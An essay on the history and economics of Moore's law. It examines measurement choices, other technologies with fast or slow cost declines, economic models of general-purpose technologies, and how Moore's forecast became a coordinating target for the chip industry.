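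A century of acceleration is compatible with several decades of progress at a nearly constant rate, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation over periods of up to about 50 years. But Koh and Magee's method also hides some of the unsteadiness. They kept only data points that set a new record, so their series can never go down. It can show periods of slow progress, but not whether the machines on sale in a given year were worse value than those of the year before.

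### Choosing what to plot

Tuomi argued in 2002 that computing's record also depends on which quantity one plots. Many charts of Moore's law show a few well-known Intel processors on a straight line. Tuomi plotted nearly all of Intel's microprocessors up to that time and found a much less regular pattern. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor appeared in the mid-1980s, and every 54 months in the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

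The transistor count then rose sharply again, partly because Intel had begun to put memory on the same chip as the processor. In 1998 one version of its Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors, and another released a couple of months later had 19 million, with all the extra transistors used for memory. Whether this counts as two and a half times as much progress depends on what the transistor count is meant to measure.

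The measured rate also depends on which date each chip is given. Memory chips holding 16 kilobits were on sale in 1976, but Tuomi thought they could equally well be dated to 1983, when manufacturers shipped the most of them. With a seven-year range, it is not hard to choose dates that make the points fit a line. Tuomi even doubted the chart in Moore's 1975 paper. Its latest point was a memory device with 16,384 bits, which Moore seemed to plot at about 32,000 components and then treat as having about 64,000, very close to the 65,000 he had predicted ten years earlier.

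Prices were no more regular. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by an average of 35 per cent a year between 1985 and 1996, but by 12 per cent in 1988 and 66 per cent in 1995. For whole computers, studies available in the early 1990s mostly found quality-adjusted prices falling by 20 to 30 per cent a year. At that rate, prices halve every two to three years, rather than every eighteen months as people often said.

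The two machines in Kurzweil's reply to Tuomi give only an average rate. If the MIT computer cost $4 million and the $2,000 machine came 35 years later, the number of instructions per second that a dollar could buy had risen about eight-million-fold. That is a doubling roughly every eighteen months, but the average would be the same if progress had come in three large jumps with none in between. Tuomi, however, inferred too much from the irregularities. A trend that speeds up and slows down can still predict the next ten years well if it is steep enough, as the arithmetic for transistors showed.

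Kurzweil divided instructions per second by price, whereas the price studies that Tuomi cited tried to value the whole computer, including its memory and disks. Even tests of the same machines can give different rates of improvement. When Nordhaus and a colleague compared two standard sets of office tasks on 30 personal computers sold in 1998 and 1999, performance for a given price improved by 38 per cent a year on one and 24 per cent on the other. They asked the tests' publishers why, but got no explanation.

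Muehlhauser and Rieber preferred computations per dollar because buyers care more about what a computer can do for the money than about its clock speed. This measure also tends to show a smooth trend because it combines several technologies, so engineers can make up for a slowdown in one with progress in another. For example, when clock speeds stalled in 2004, chip makers put several processors on a chip.

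Progress in a single computer component could slow even while people still wanted it, as happened with DRAM memory chips. For about twenty years, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of these chips every three years, or 59 per cent growth a year. From 1998 capacity doubled only every two years, or 41 per cent a year, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once, or 19 per cent a year. According to the source Muehlhauser and Rieber cite, growth slowed because the chips were difficult to make.

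Progress in hard disks slowed for a different reason. The cost of storing a gigabyte had been falling exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose, and they were still comparatively flat when Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote in 2014. Almost every organisation was using disks by then, but this did not protect a supply that depended on factories in one flood plain. Steady research funding, which wide demand may well provide, does not guarantee steady improvement.

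### Narrow technologies that improved quickly

DNA sequencing is the clearest evidence that a technology can improve fast without being widely useful. Its customers are mainly laboratories, yet between 2001 and 2013 the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell by an average of 57 per cent a year, faster than anything else Farmer and Lafond studied, including computing. But its progress was extremely uneven, and so not reliable. The cost fell by 81 per cent in a year one standard deviation better than average, and by 1 per cent in a year one standard deviation worse.

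Solar panels improved more slowly and for longer. The price of a watt of capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation, from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. Nuclear power, which went into commercial use at about the same time, became two or three times more expensive. Since both technologies supply electricity to the same customers, the breadth of demand cannot explain why only solar became cheaper.

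Hard disks are harder to classify because they do only one thing but are sold to everyone who buys computers. They improved slightly faster than transistors, and as Farmer and Lafond point out, their performance depends on physical factors unrelated to transistor density. This is a problem for any explanation that relies only on the physics of shrinking transistors. Naik's explanation fits rather better, because transistors and disks shared a market.

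But disks improved through a series of inventions, not by refining a single one. *The real cost of sequencing*, a 2016 paper on the computing needs of genetics, describes both Moore's law and the similar trend in disk storage as a series of overlapping S-shaped curves, each produced by one innovation that improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On this account, a long, smooth trend requires the next innovation to be ready when the current one slows down. A large market makes it more likely that several groups are working on candidates, though the cost records do not show that this happened.

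Wide use did not guarantee fast progress either. Aluminium is used in aircraft, buildings, cables and drink cans, but its cost fell by about 2 per cent a year. Crude oil, petrol and coal showed no significant improvement in Farmer and Lafond's data. Coal's price has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, though coal powered most of industry for much of that time.

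A fair test of whether wide usefulness makes progress more reliable needs a measure of breadth that ignores how well the technology turned out. The label "general-purpose technology" doesn't meet this requirement, because a general-purpose technology has to keep improving. An economist might exclude coal and aluminium for that reason, but the argument would then be circular, since technologies chosen partly for their rapid improvement will be found to have improved rapidly. The 2017 paper *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* notes that one reason people call chips general-purpose technologies is that they improved so rapidly.

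Singh and colleagues sorted 97 per cent of US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimated how fast each technology improves from how central its patents are in the citation network. A patent is central, roughly, if many chains of citations pass through it. In earlier work on 30 technologies with measured rates of improvement, centrality was by far the best predictor among the patent statistics tested. The estimates run from 1.9 per cent a year for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8 per cent for network management software, and most of the fastest-improving technologies are software.

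This gives some support for a link between how central a technology is among other technologies and how fast it improves. But a technology may be central because it borrows ideas from many fields, which DNA sequencing could do without having many kinds of customer. Fast progress might also make a technology's patents central, if inventors prefer to build on whatever is improving. The highest estimates need particular caution because hardly anyone has measured long-run progress in software directly. None of these estimates concerns how steady the improvement was.

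Singh and colleagues found no strong relationship between the number of patents in a technology and how fast it improved. Patent counts tend to rise with research spending, so if pooling resources were enough to speed up progress, the technologies with the most patents should have been among the fastest to improve.

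## Economic models of technologies with many uses

Economists can add users to a model while keeping everything else the same, which lets them isolate the effect of wide use. Cost records don't allow this because other things were changing at the same time. In the standard model of general-purpose technologies, each new kind of user makes the technology more valuable to improve, which supports part of Naik's argument. But the model also implies that firms acting separately will improve the technology too little.

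### Improvements that depend on each other

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1995. In their model, one firm makes a core technology, such as a chip, and many industries build products with it. Each industry must also do its own research. A maker of cash registers, for example, gets nothing from better chips until it has designed an electronic register.

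Call the quality of the chip *z*, its price *w*, and the level of industry *a*'s own technology *T*ₐ. Before paying for its research, the industry earns Πₐ(*w*, *z*, *T*ₐ). It chooses *T*ₐ to maximise

Πₐ(*w*, *z*, *T*ₐ) − *C*ₐ(*T*ₐ)

where *C*ₐ(*T*ₐ) is the cost of that research. The chip maker sells *X*ₐ chips to industry *a*, and each chip costs *c* to make. It chooses the price and the quality to maximise

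(*w* − *c*) × Σ*X*ₐ − *C*(*z*)

where Σ adds up the sales to all the industries and *C*(*z*) is the cost of reaching quality *z*.

The main assumption is that research by the makers of a technology and research by the industries that use it make each other more profitable. A better chip raises the return on designing an electronic cash register, and a better register sells more chips, which raises the return on chip research. So when the chip maker improves its product, the user industries do more research, demand for chips grows, and the chip maker has a reason to improve its product again. As long as each round adds less than the one before, the process levels off.

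Research by the chip maker and its customers settles at too low a level under ordinary buying and selling, a result Bresnahan and Trajtenberg summed up as "too little, too late". This happens because the chip maker ignores whatever its customers gain beyond the price they pay, and the customers ignore the extra profit that their purchases bring the chip maker. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chip maker receives 60 cents of every extra dollar of value and its customers keep 40 cents. The chip maker will stop its research once another dollar of spending would create less than $1.67 of value, and the customers will stop theirs at $2.50. Together they would gain by continuing until a dollar of research created only a dollar of value. Giving the chip maker a larger share would encourage its research but discourage its customers'.

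User industries also affect one another. If banks do little to find new uses for computers, the chip maker sells fewer chips and spends less on improving them, and hospitals end up with worse chips. Adding industries to the model therefore increases the possible gains from research, but also the number of firms that ignore how their research benefits others.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also found that progress can slow on both sides if neither can predict what the other will do. Suppose a new product takes two years to design and needs chips twice as good as today's. If a firm is confident that chips will be that good in two years, it can start designing now and have its product ready when they arrive. If it waits to see the chips first, its product will be two years late, and the chip maker will miss out on two years of sales to that firm.

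This is one reason a public forecast such as Moore's law might be especially useful for a general-purpose technology. A supplier with a single customer can agree on a timetable privately, but a chip maker cannot negotiate with every industry that might one day use its chips. All of those industries can read a public forecast.

### Who pays

Suppose an improvement to chips costs 30 and is worth 5 to each of ten industries. The total value is 50, so the improvement is worth making, but no single industry would spend 30 to gain 5.

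The industries could agree to share the cost, so that each would pay 3 and come out 2 ahead. But an industry that refused to join could still buy the better chips, and would gain the full 5 if the others went ahead. Economists call this free-riding. The others probably would go ahead after one refusal, since nine industries paying 3.33 each would still make a profit. Even seven would make a small one. With only six, each would pay 5 and make no profit, so four refusals would end the project.

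Wide use can even make pooling harder. A single customer who stood to gain the whole 50 would pay the 30 alone. If the 50 were divided evenly among a hundred industries, each would gain only 0.5, and somebody would have to persuade at least sixty of them to contribute. An army or a telephone monopoly may therefore find it easier to fund research than many scattered beneficiaries would.

The improvement could also go ahead without any agreement. One seller could pay the 30 and recover it by selling better chips, provided it captured at least 60 per cent of the total value. Customers could not free-ride so easily, because they would have to buy the chips to benefit. The seller can capture a smaller share if more industries use the chips. If each industry still gains 5, the required share falls to 30 per cent with twenty industries and to 6 per cent with a hundred.

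More users can make research easier to fund through sales but harder to fund through agreements to pool resources. Heavy research spending by chip makers would therefore not show that anyone pooled resources. Showing that requires evidence of agreements, such as membership fees paid to a research consortium.

Sales can also depend on shared expectations. Suppose that each of the ten industries must spend 1 on redesigning its products to benefit from the better chips, and that the seller captures 70 per cent of the value. If all ten redesign, the seller earns 35, and each industry keeps 1.5, or 0.5 after its own costs. If the seller expects only eight to redesign, it will not go ahead, because 28 in earnings would be too little. If the industries expect the seller not to go ahead, none of them will redesign. Either outcome will happen if everyone expects it, so a trusted forecast can determine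 whether the improvement is made. However, a forecast could not make an improvement that cost 60 worthwhile, because the total value would still be only 50.

How much of the value a real seller captures is uncertain. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, 2026) estimates what US public firms gained from cutting their production costs in 2015. A firm received roughly the cost saving on its existing output. It did not receive the additional profit margins, its own and those of firms further down the supply chain, on the extra output that the lower costs made possible. These margins averaged 26 per cent of the saving, so by this measure the firm captured about 79 per cent of the value, more than enough in the example with ten industries.

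The firm's share looks much smaller when the estimate includes what other firms learn from its research. Okumura calculated that, with this included, research by patenting firms was worth 6.24 times as much to society as to the firm that did it, so the firm captured about 16 per cent. At that rate, the improvement costing 30 would need 38 industries instead of ten. An older accounting method, applied to the same data, gives a ratio of 2.62, which would require 16 industries. These figures are for small improvements at companies of all kinds, so they are weak evidence about chip makers in particular. But they suggest that 60 per cent may be optimistic when rivals can learn from the research.

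Free-riding can also occur inside a single organisation. *The Data Hydration Gap* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a company whose units each decide what data to prepare. In the model, the units invest too little in data that the others could reuse. Central funding or suitable rewards can correct this. The model has not been fitted to real companies, but it suggests that even a company with many potential users for its data still needs to decide who pays to prepare it.

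### Buyers at every price

Under Naik's requirement, each small drop in price should bring in new buyers, so the buyers who do most to push a technology forward change as it gets cheaper. *Supply, demand, and technological progress* uses the example of mobile phones. Rich people created the demand for them in 1994 and middle-income people in 2004, and by 2014 many poor people could afford one. If today's buyers pay $100 and the next group will pay only $1, the research needed to reach that group may cost too much, however large the group is. Computing was unlikely to have such a gap, because an army, a bank and a toy maker will pay very different amounts for a calculation.

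A few rich customers can pay for the early stages of a technology, with a variety of buyers becoming more important later. Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, describes the first commercial uses of artificial intelligence as narrow but extremely profitable, and argues that the technology would need further inventions to become general-purpose.

Naik's argument also requires people to keep wanting more computing. Suppose the price of a unit of computing halves. If customers respond by buying twice as much, they spend the same amount, and the incentive to halve the price again is roughly unchanged. If they buy three times as much at each halving, their spending rises by half each time and is about 58 times as high after ten halvings. If they buy only 1.8 times as much, their spending falls by a tenth each time and is about a third of its original level after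 ten. Small differences in how strongly buyers respond can determine whether the money for research grows or runs out.

Naik doubted that people's wants grow in proportion to what they already have. Naik's 270-megabyte hard disk in the 1990s filled up with ordinary documents and a few games, but with a 500-gigabyte disk bought in 2013, Naik no longer had to think about space when saving books or music. In 2005 Naik paid about $50 for a 128-megabyte flash drive, and in 2012 paid $32 for two drives with 500 times as much space in total. A few friends said they would pay between $45 and $85 for a one-terabyte drive, when $85 bought about an eighth of that capacity.

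This evidence is anecdotal and concerns households. One reader pointed out that cheaper flash memory would also go into phones and solid-state drives. Demand for a component with many uses can grow after demand for one product has levelled off. Naik was not sure that memory prices were what limited storage in phones. Another reader argued that money people no longer wanted to spend on disks would go to other technologies. That might keep technology as a whole advancing, but it would not keep disks improving on schedule.

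New inventions can also revive demand. A faster processor may make new programs possible, and these may need more storage. Naik accepted this but thought it made steady exponential progress less likely, because several technologies would have to advance together and a delay in one could reduce demand for the rest. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, advances in a technology and in its uses reinforce each other, so a slowdown in one can also slow the other. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth later argued that this had happened in computing.

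### Large demand and steady demand

Even if a technology attracts plenty of money on average, the money may arrive irregularly. A broad customer base should help, because some customers will be spending more while others are cutting back. Suppose there are *n* buyers of equal size, each buyer's spending has a standard deviation of 20 per cent a year, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. The standard deviation of their total spending, as a percentage of its average, is then

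20% × √((1 − *ρ*)/*n* + *ρ*)

With 25 independent buyers, total spending varies by 4 per cent. If their spending has a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because they all suffer in the same recessions, the total varies by about 10.6 per cent. Adding more buyers then hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would leave the variation at 10 per cent. If the 25 buyers are independent but one accounts for half of all spending, the total varies by about 10.2 per cent.

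The chip industry's sales have sometimes fluctuated much more than this. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, they fell 32 per cent, from about $204 billion in 2000 to $139 billion in 2001. That fall is eight times the standard deviation for independent buyers and three times that for correlated buyers. Many customers had bought heavily during the internet boom and cut their orders together when it ended, so having many kinds of customers did not protect chip makers from the slump.

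Progress does not have to fall with sales, though. A chip maker can borrow or use its savings to continue research during a slump and have a better product ready for the recovery. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computing fell by an average of 46 per cent a year between 1995 and 2006, although that average could include a year or two of slow progress. If progress stayed steady through slumps, the way firms planned and financed research probably contributed more than the variety of their customers.

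Naik pointed out that a fall in demand does not undo earlier progress. An airline that loses passengers can move its planes to other routes, and fares may rise again. But a chip maker that has learned a cheaper process still knows it when orders fall, and even if the firm fails, somebody will probably buy the knowledge. Naik therefore thought that the technology bubble of 1998–2001 had permanently lowered the cost of chips and internet equipment, but conceded that the money might have been better spent elsewhere.

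Hirano, Kishi and Toda (2025), in *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles*, developed a model in which a general-purpose technology creates a stock market bubble. New knowledge at first helps knowledge-intensive production more than it helps unskilled labour, and share prices grow faster than dividends. Under certain assumptions about people's attitude to risk and how easily firms can substitute one input for another, shares must sell for more than their future dividends justify, even though everybody knows that the bubble will eventually burst. It bursts when the technology matures and its benefits even out. Until then, new companies can raise more money by selling shares and hire more researchers, whose discoveries remain useful after the bubble bursts.

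In this model, wide usefulness brings in more research money and helps cause a crash. The model doesn't explain the chip industry's repeated slumps, since its bubble bursts only once and never returns. But it describes how a general-purpose technology could disturb many of its customers at once, which the calculation with independent buyers rules out.

Some models predict uneven growth for a different reason. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg assume that each new general-purpose technology needs complementary inventions before it becomes very useful. Output grows slowly or falls while firms develop these inventions, and rises faster once enough of them exist. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey object that early models of this kind relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as that only one general-purpose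 technology exists at a time and that everyone recognises its value from the start. Later models do not always produce a slowdown or a surge.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and likewise found no general productivity boost from the spread of electric power. But all this evidence concerns economic growth, and chips could improve on schedule for years while their users were still working out what to do with them.

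### Whether the category is useful

In a talk reported in *Notes from the Economic History Association Meeting* (Langlois 2008), the economic historian Alexander Field argued against the concept of a "general-purpose technology", or at least against the vague way much of the literature used it. In 2011 Field pointed out that the cotton gin, a single-purpose machine, arguably had large economic effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but was only a small improvement on earlier pens. He also questioned whether steam, electricity and computing had enough in common to belong in one category.

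Bekar and colleagues reply that a general-purpose technology must have six characteristics. It must develop together with its supporting technologies, make many other inventions possible, and typically help to transform society. It must also have no close substitutes, be useful across much of the economy, and develop from a crude early form. The felt-tipped pen does not qualify because other pens can do its job. The cotton gin's large effects do not contradict their definition, since they never claimed that only general-purpose technologies could have large effects. They accept that some cases will be borderline, but say the same is true of monopoly and other categories that economists find useful.

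Historians have had trouble with these boundaries. Reviewing *Economic Transformations*, a book by the same three economists, Mokyr (2006) noted that a general-purpose technology complements many others, but "how many is a lot the reader must decide". The book's list included ships but not screws, although almost every machine uses screws. Mokyr also thought the book confused technologies that go into making many products, such as electric power, with those that provide a single service to many customers, such as ships. Both kinds could qualify for Naik's purposes, since what matters is how many different buyers would pay for an improvement.

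Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents to test whether electricity fit the usual definitions of a general purpose technology. They concluded that it did not, because later patents citing electrical inventions came from a narrower range of fields than those citing chemical ones. Bekar and colleagues reply that hardly anyone who patents a vacuum cleaner or a radio cites the invention of electric power, and that the study left out computers and communications for lack of data. Their criticism of the patent data is convincing, but it is hard to see how anyone could meet their own standard for ruling out electricity. They accept that someone could rule out the felt-tipped pen by listing all its uses and showing that it has close substitutes, and they would require a similarly exhaustive study of electricity.

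As with coal and aluminium, a technology that has improved too little may not count as general-purpose, so the label is a poor basis for testing Naik's claim. Bekar and colleagues say that hydrogen fuel cells have many of the characteristics that could make them general-purpose, but that nobody has yet made them efficient enough for wide use. A fairer comparison would start with every technology that, at some early date, seemed likely to have many uses, including fuel cells, and measure how much each has improved since.

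## How Moore's prediction became an industry target

A public forecast can help firms that must invest before they know what others will do, but only if those firms plan around it. Moore, however, wrote his to interest customers in designing Fairchild's more complex chips into their new systems, according to the Computer History Museum. The forecast began as an internal Fairchild paper, *The future of integrated electronics* (Moore, 1965), which the trade magazine *Electronics* edited and published.

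Customers had to be persuaded to buy chips. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), Moore recalled that the main buyer was the military, because a chip cost much more than the same circuit built from separate parts. Other buyers doubted that they would ever get the chips they needed. Only 10 to 20 per cent of transistors came out working, and critics reasoned that a chip with eight transistors would work only if all eight did. At 20 per cent each, fewer than three chips in a million would work. But the critics assumed that each transistor failed independently. As the engineer Chris Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, one flaw in the silicon could ruin several neighbouring transistors at once, so eight packed closely together were not much more likely to fail than one alone.

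In *Gordon E. Moore* (Gibbs, 1997), Moore said he noticed the yearly doubling while writing his article. He had no idea how precise his extrapolation was, but his argument that complex chips would become the cheapest way to buy electronics did not depend on its precision.

Other executives were making forecasts too, but theirs did not fit together. In 1964 the leading firms had no common picture of the next decade, let alone a timetable. At a conference that year, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to be making 750 million logic gates (small circuits that each perform one step of logic) a year in about ten years. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips, and Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. If all three were right, the whole industry would need only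 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. Moore thought Haggerty perceptive and Knowles ridiculous, but the industry reached Knowles's figure and went far beyond Haggerty's.

### When chip makers began to plan around it

Intel did not set out to follow Moore's law either, according to Moore and his colleague Andy Grove. In *How Intel Took Moore's Law from Idea To Ideology*, Schlender (2002) asked them whether living up to the law had been a goal when the company began in 1968. Moore said they had just tried to advance the technology as fast as made sense. Grove said they never made the law part of the company's mission and "just took it for granted". Moore thought Intel had really started to push the pace only in the few chip generations before the interview.

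Events after Moore's 1975 paper also suggest that the industry was not yet using his forecasts as targets. He expected yearly doubling to last about five more years, because Intel was developing charge-coupled memories, which waste almost none of the chip's surface. But radiation from the memories' own packaging erased stored data, and Intel gave up on them after one product. The pace immediately slowed to a doubling every two years, instead of slowing around 1980. Firms trying to keep to Moore's timetable would have looked hard for another way to keep doubling every year. Moore later told Ethan Mollick, a management researcher at MIT, that he didn't think anybody had been planning a business around the 1975 forecast.

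Historians disagree about when Moore's prediction became an industry target. Christophe Lécuyer, in an article in *Enterprise and Society*, puts the change early, arguing that managers at Fairchild and then at Intel used Moore's law to drive the development of new chips. His sources include a biography of Moore, a book by the Intel manager Albert Yu and earlier studies of how Intel made its first products. Mollick, writing in 2006, dates the change to the late 1970s and the 1980s and attributes it mainly to foreign competition. He relied on interviews with Moore, articles from the period and the records of 43 memory chips.

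The two accounts conflict less if a firm can follow a trend without naming it. Moore told Schlender that he couldn't bring himself to say "Moore's law" until the late 1980s or so. Intel could well have planned each new memory chip to hold four times as much as the last while he still avoided the phrase. Documents from the time are better evidence of how Intel planned than the memories of Moore, who was embarrassed to have a law named after him. Intel's pace could become an industry target only if its rivals adopted it too.

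Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, named Moore's law and did much to spread it. In 1967 Moore asked him how small transistors could get, and Mead worked out that they would perform better as they shrank. The technology writer Kevin Kelly reports in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, on The Technium, that Mead took this message to electronics companies, universities and the military, and got an updated graph from Moore before each trip.

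Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, brought Moore's 1975 graph to a wider public in 1977 with articles in *Science* and *Scientific American*. Moore had plotted only chips that came close to the limit of what manufacturers could make, and he had no points between 1965 and 1968 because he could not find any such chips. Mollick noticed that Noyce left out this qualification. Noyce's readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth, which made the trend look safer to plan on than it had been.

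Competition from Japanese firms then made it more costly to fall behind the pace. Manufacturers sold DRAM in generations, each with four times the capacity of the one before. American companies had introduced the 16-kilobit chip in 1976. For the 64-kilobit chip, they tried techniques that they expected to need for the generation after it, and ran into long delays. Japanese firms simply enlarged their 16-kilobit designs and beat most of the American companies to market by almost two years. By 1983 the Japanese firms had three-quarters of the world's DRAM sales. Mollick argues that in earlier years such delays would have postponed the whole generation, because so few firms could make the chips. With foreign competitors in the market, a late company would lose customers to them.

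Moore told Gibbs that his law was "the best thing I ever did to the Japanese semiconductor industry". He said the industry had seemed to move in random directions until the Japanese saw that each generation of memory chips had four times the capacity of the last, and knew where the industry was going. But a firm could guess the next chip's capacity without Moore's law, so Japanese managers might have aimed for the same product even if he had never published anything.

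Mollick found that the density of DRAM chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. This trend accounted for 76 per cent of the variation among his 43 chips. He took its persistence as a sign that the industry had made Moore's pace an institution. But his own history also supports a simpler possibility, that DRAM progress would have been steady even without a target. By then manufacturers had settled on one basic kind of transistor, and a DRAM chip is one small circuit repeated many times.

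### Why a shared date helps

Making a chip takes many steps, and a change to one usually forces changes to others. To print finer lines, a chip maker needs a better printing machine, a light-sensitive coating that can hold finer detail, and new ways to etch the pattern into the silicon. Different companies supply these, and each has to start work years before it can sell anything.

Suppose that the printing machine is ready in 1990, the coating in 1991 and the chip maker's factory in 1993. Production can't start until 1993, so the machine's maker waits three years for its first sales and the coating's maker waits two. Both could have used that time to improve their products. If all three companies had aimed at 1992, neither supplier would have waited, and the chip maker would have known that it had to hurry. Whether 1992 is the best possible year matters little, as long as each company expects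 the others to be ready then.

The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to a law that Congress passes, because he thinks the industry's leading institutions in effect legislated it to coordinate themselves. Cyrus Mody, another historian, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that companies need a shared target when they depend on each other's research but cannot see much of it. Mody adds that this need grew as more chip makers copied Fairchild and Intel, which kept their researchers close to the factory floor and left long-range research to others. That work moved to equipment suppliers, universities and governments. A common timetable would have been far more useful in the 1990s than in the 1960s, when a large company could do most of the research itself.

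By the 1990s the industry was writing its target dates into formal roadmaps. Raj Gupta, the head of the materials supplier Rohm and Haas, said the roadmaps specified what performance chip makers needed from new materials and by when.

Sociologists have described how expectations like these come to bind the people who share them. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie argues that firms help keep a trend steady by investing on the assumption that it will continue, and he rejects the idea that a technology follows a natural path. Van Lente argued in *Promising technology* (1993) that promises turn into requirements. An engineer who promises a denser chip may be free to fail at first, but not once customers have designed products that need it and suppliers have built the tools to make it. Van Lente and Arie Rip later described a shared expectation as a structure that exists only in prospect until people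 fill it in by acting on it.

On this view, companies will pursue the target even if nobody is enthusiastic about it. A chief executive who privately doubts it will still spend money to meet it, for fear that other companies will. Mody thinks even the managers with the most power over Moore's law felt locked into it for this reason.

A shared date reduces the risk of being ready at the wrong time, but the work can still fail. If ten suppliers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting the date, the chance that all ten will meet it is about 35 per cent. Chip makers had expected to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength than the light they were using, as early as 2004. But in 2015, Mack wrote in IEEE Spectrum that they were still waiting for it and were printing their finest patterns in two passes instead.

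### Fear of falling behind

Moore explained his industry's behaviour mostly by what happened to firms that lagged. In *Moore's Law at 40*, he wrote that chip makers in effect sell real estate, at a price that stayed near a billion dollars an acre for as long as he was in the business. If a new generation fits twice as many components into the same area, a firm one generation behind must process two acres of silicon to make what its rivals get from one. Its products are also slower, and it misses out on the newest chips, which earned the highest profits. Moore called this combination "competitively catastrophic".

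The pressure reached individual researchers. The Technium quotes Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at Bell Labs, as saying that management expected a researcher and 999 colleagues to double the performance of the company's processors in eighteen months or lose their jobs. He contrasted this with asking a brilliant scientist to find something that would leapfrog the competition. Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, was gentler in a 2002 interview that Laws cites. He called Moore's law a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel accepted, and said the company did not regard growing complexity as an excuse for missing it.

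Firms moved faster than the law's timetable required. Once the industry realised that a new chip generation was arriving every three years, Moore wrote, companies began moving to a new one every two years "to get a bit ahead of the competition". Since each generation doubled the density of components, this raised the rate of improvement from about 26 to 41 per cent a year. Moore offered this as a strong example of how awareness of the trend had driven the industry. It is probably the best evidence that the law changed anything, although it comes from the recollections of an interested party. But it shows that the law made progress faster and, for a time, less steady, so a forecast based on the three-year cycle would have been wrong.

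Hard disks followed a similar course. For 35 years IBM set the pace, improving the density of its disks by about 25 per cent a year. It owned the patents, and Kelly reports that this rate kept its profit margins high. Because IBM had few rivals, it could keep to a steady planned pace, and its forecasts about disks should have been easy to get right. Then competitors began selling smaller disks whose density was improving much faster. In about 1990 this competition led IBM to abandon its schedule and order an increase to 60 per cent a year. By the late 1990s the rate was over 100 per cent.

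So the fear of falling behind only partly explains Naik's puzzle. It gives firms a reason to keep up with the expected pace, but also a reason to exceed it if they can. Progress will then be regular only if going faster is difficult or risky. American memory makers found that it could be in the early 1980s, when they tried to use next-generation techniques too early and lost the market for the current generation.

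### Whether the trend needed believers

Chip makers began doubling the number of components on a chip before anyone treated the doubling as a target, so they did not start in order to comply with Moore's law. The first point on Moore's graph is a single transistor from 1959. Mead named the law in about 1975, Noyce publicised it in 1977, and Mollick found that the industry's pace was closely identified with it only by the mid-1980s.

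Kelly presses this objection in The Technium, arguing that a trend which starts before people notice it must depend in some way on the materials. Hard disks had been improving exponentially since 1956, about fifty years before anyone named a law for the trend. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the cost of DNA sequencing, reviewers replied that they knew of no evidence for an exponential fall. The laboratories cutting the cost could hardly have been trying to keep up with a curve that their field had not noticed.

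Kelly also asks why solar panels did not improve like chips if belief was all it took, since investors would gladly have believed in them. Solar panel prices did fall exponentially in Farmer and Lafond's records, contrary to what Kelly says, but they fell more slowly than chip prices, so the difference in speed still needs explaining. Kelly answers that the fastest-improving technologies all work by making things smaller, which takes little energy. This explanation fits chips and disks better than DNA sequencing, which Carlson told him had become cheaper mostly through new methods, cheaper chemicals and doing more of the work in parallel.

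Most of the dispute disappears once Kelly allows that money and policy can change the speed. For example, the cost of sending data halved every 79 months until the United States deregulated telecommunications in about 1993, then every 12 months with competition and new optical equipment. Kelly concludes that the materials make some exponential trend inevitable, while society decides how steep it will be. But a forecaster has to know the rate, and materials that permit a doubling every one, two or six years cannot explain why chip makers kept fairly close to two.

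The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis think a self-fulfilling prediction is too weak to explain more than fifty years of growth. They note that people might like a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, but wishing will not produce one. Unlike cars, chips consist of enormous numbers of identical parts. Engineers can fit twice as many into the same area by making each part about 30 per cent shorter and narrower, and can later do the same again. Denning and Lewis add that whole computers also improved exponentially. A supercomputer's speed depends on at least eight technologies besides the chips, and Moore's prediction covered none of them.

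This is a convincing reply to the view that belief was sufficient, which Mead came close to stating. He described Moore's law as "not a law of physics" but a matter of human belief, and thought people limit themselves by what they allow themselves to consider possible. But he had done some of the physics himself, and his lectures gave engineers a technical reason to believe. A target may change how many engineers try to reach it and when they finish if they have a known method, but the same target would do nothing for petrol engines, where they have no such method.

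Chips could keep improving even if some people in the industry doubted Moore's law. IBM scientists predicted in 1978 that it had ten years left, and in 1988 they made the same prediction again, but chips kept improving. As Kelly points out, an announcement that progress was over would fail as soon as one firm ignored it and pushed ahead, because the others would have to follow. This rivalry makes the pace much sturdier than an ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy.

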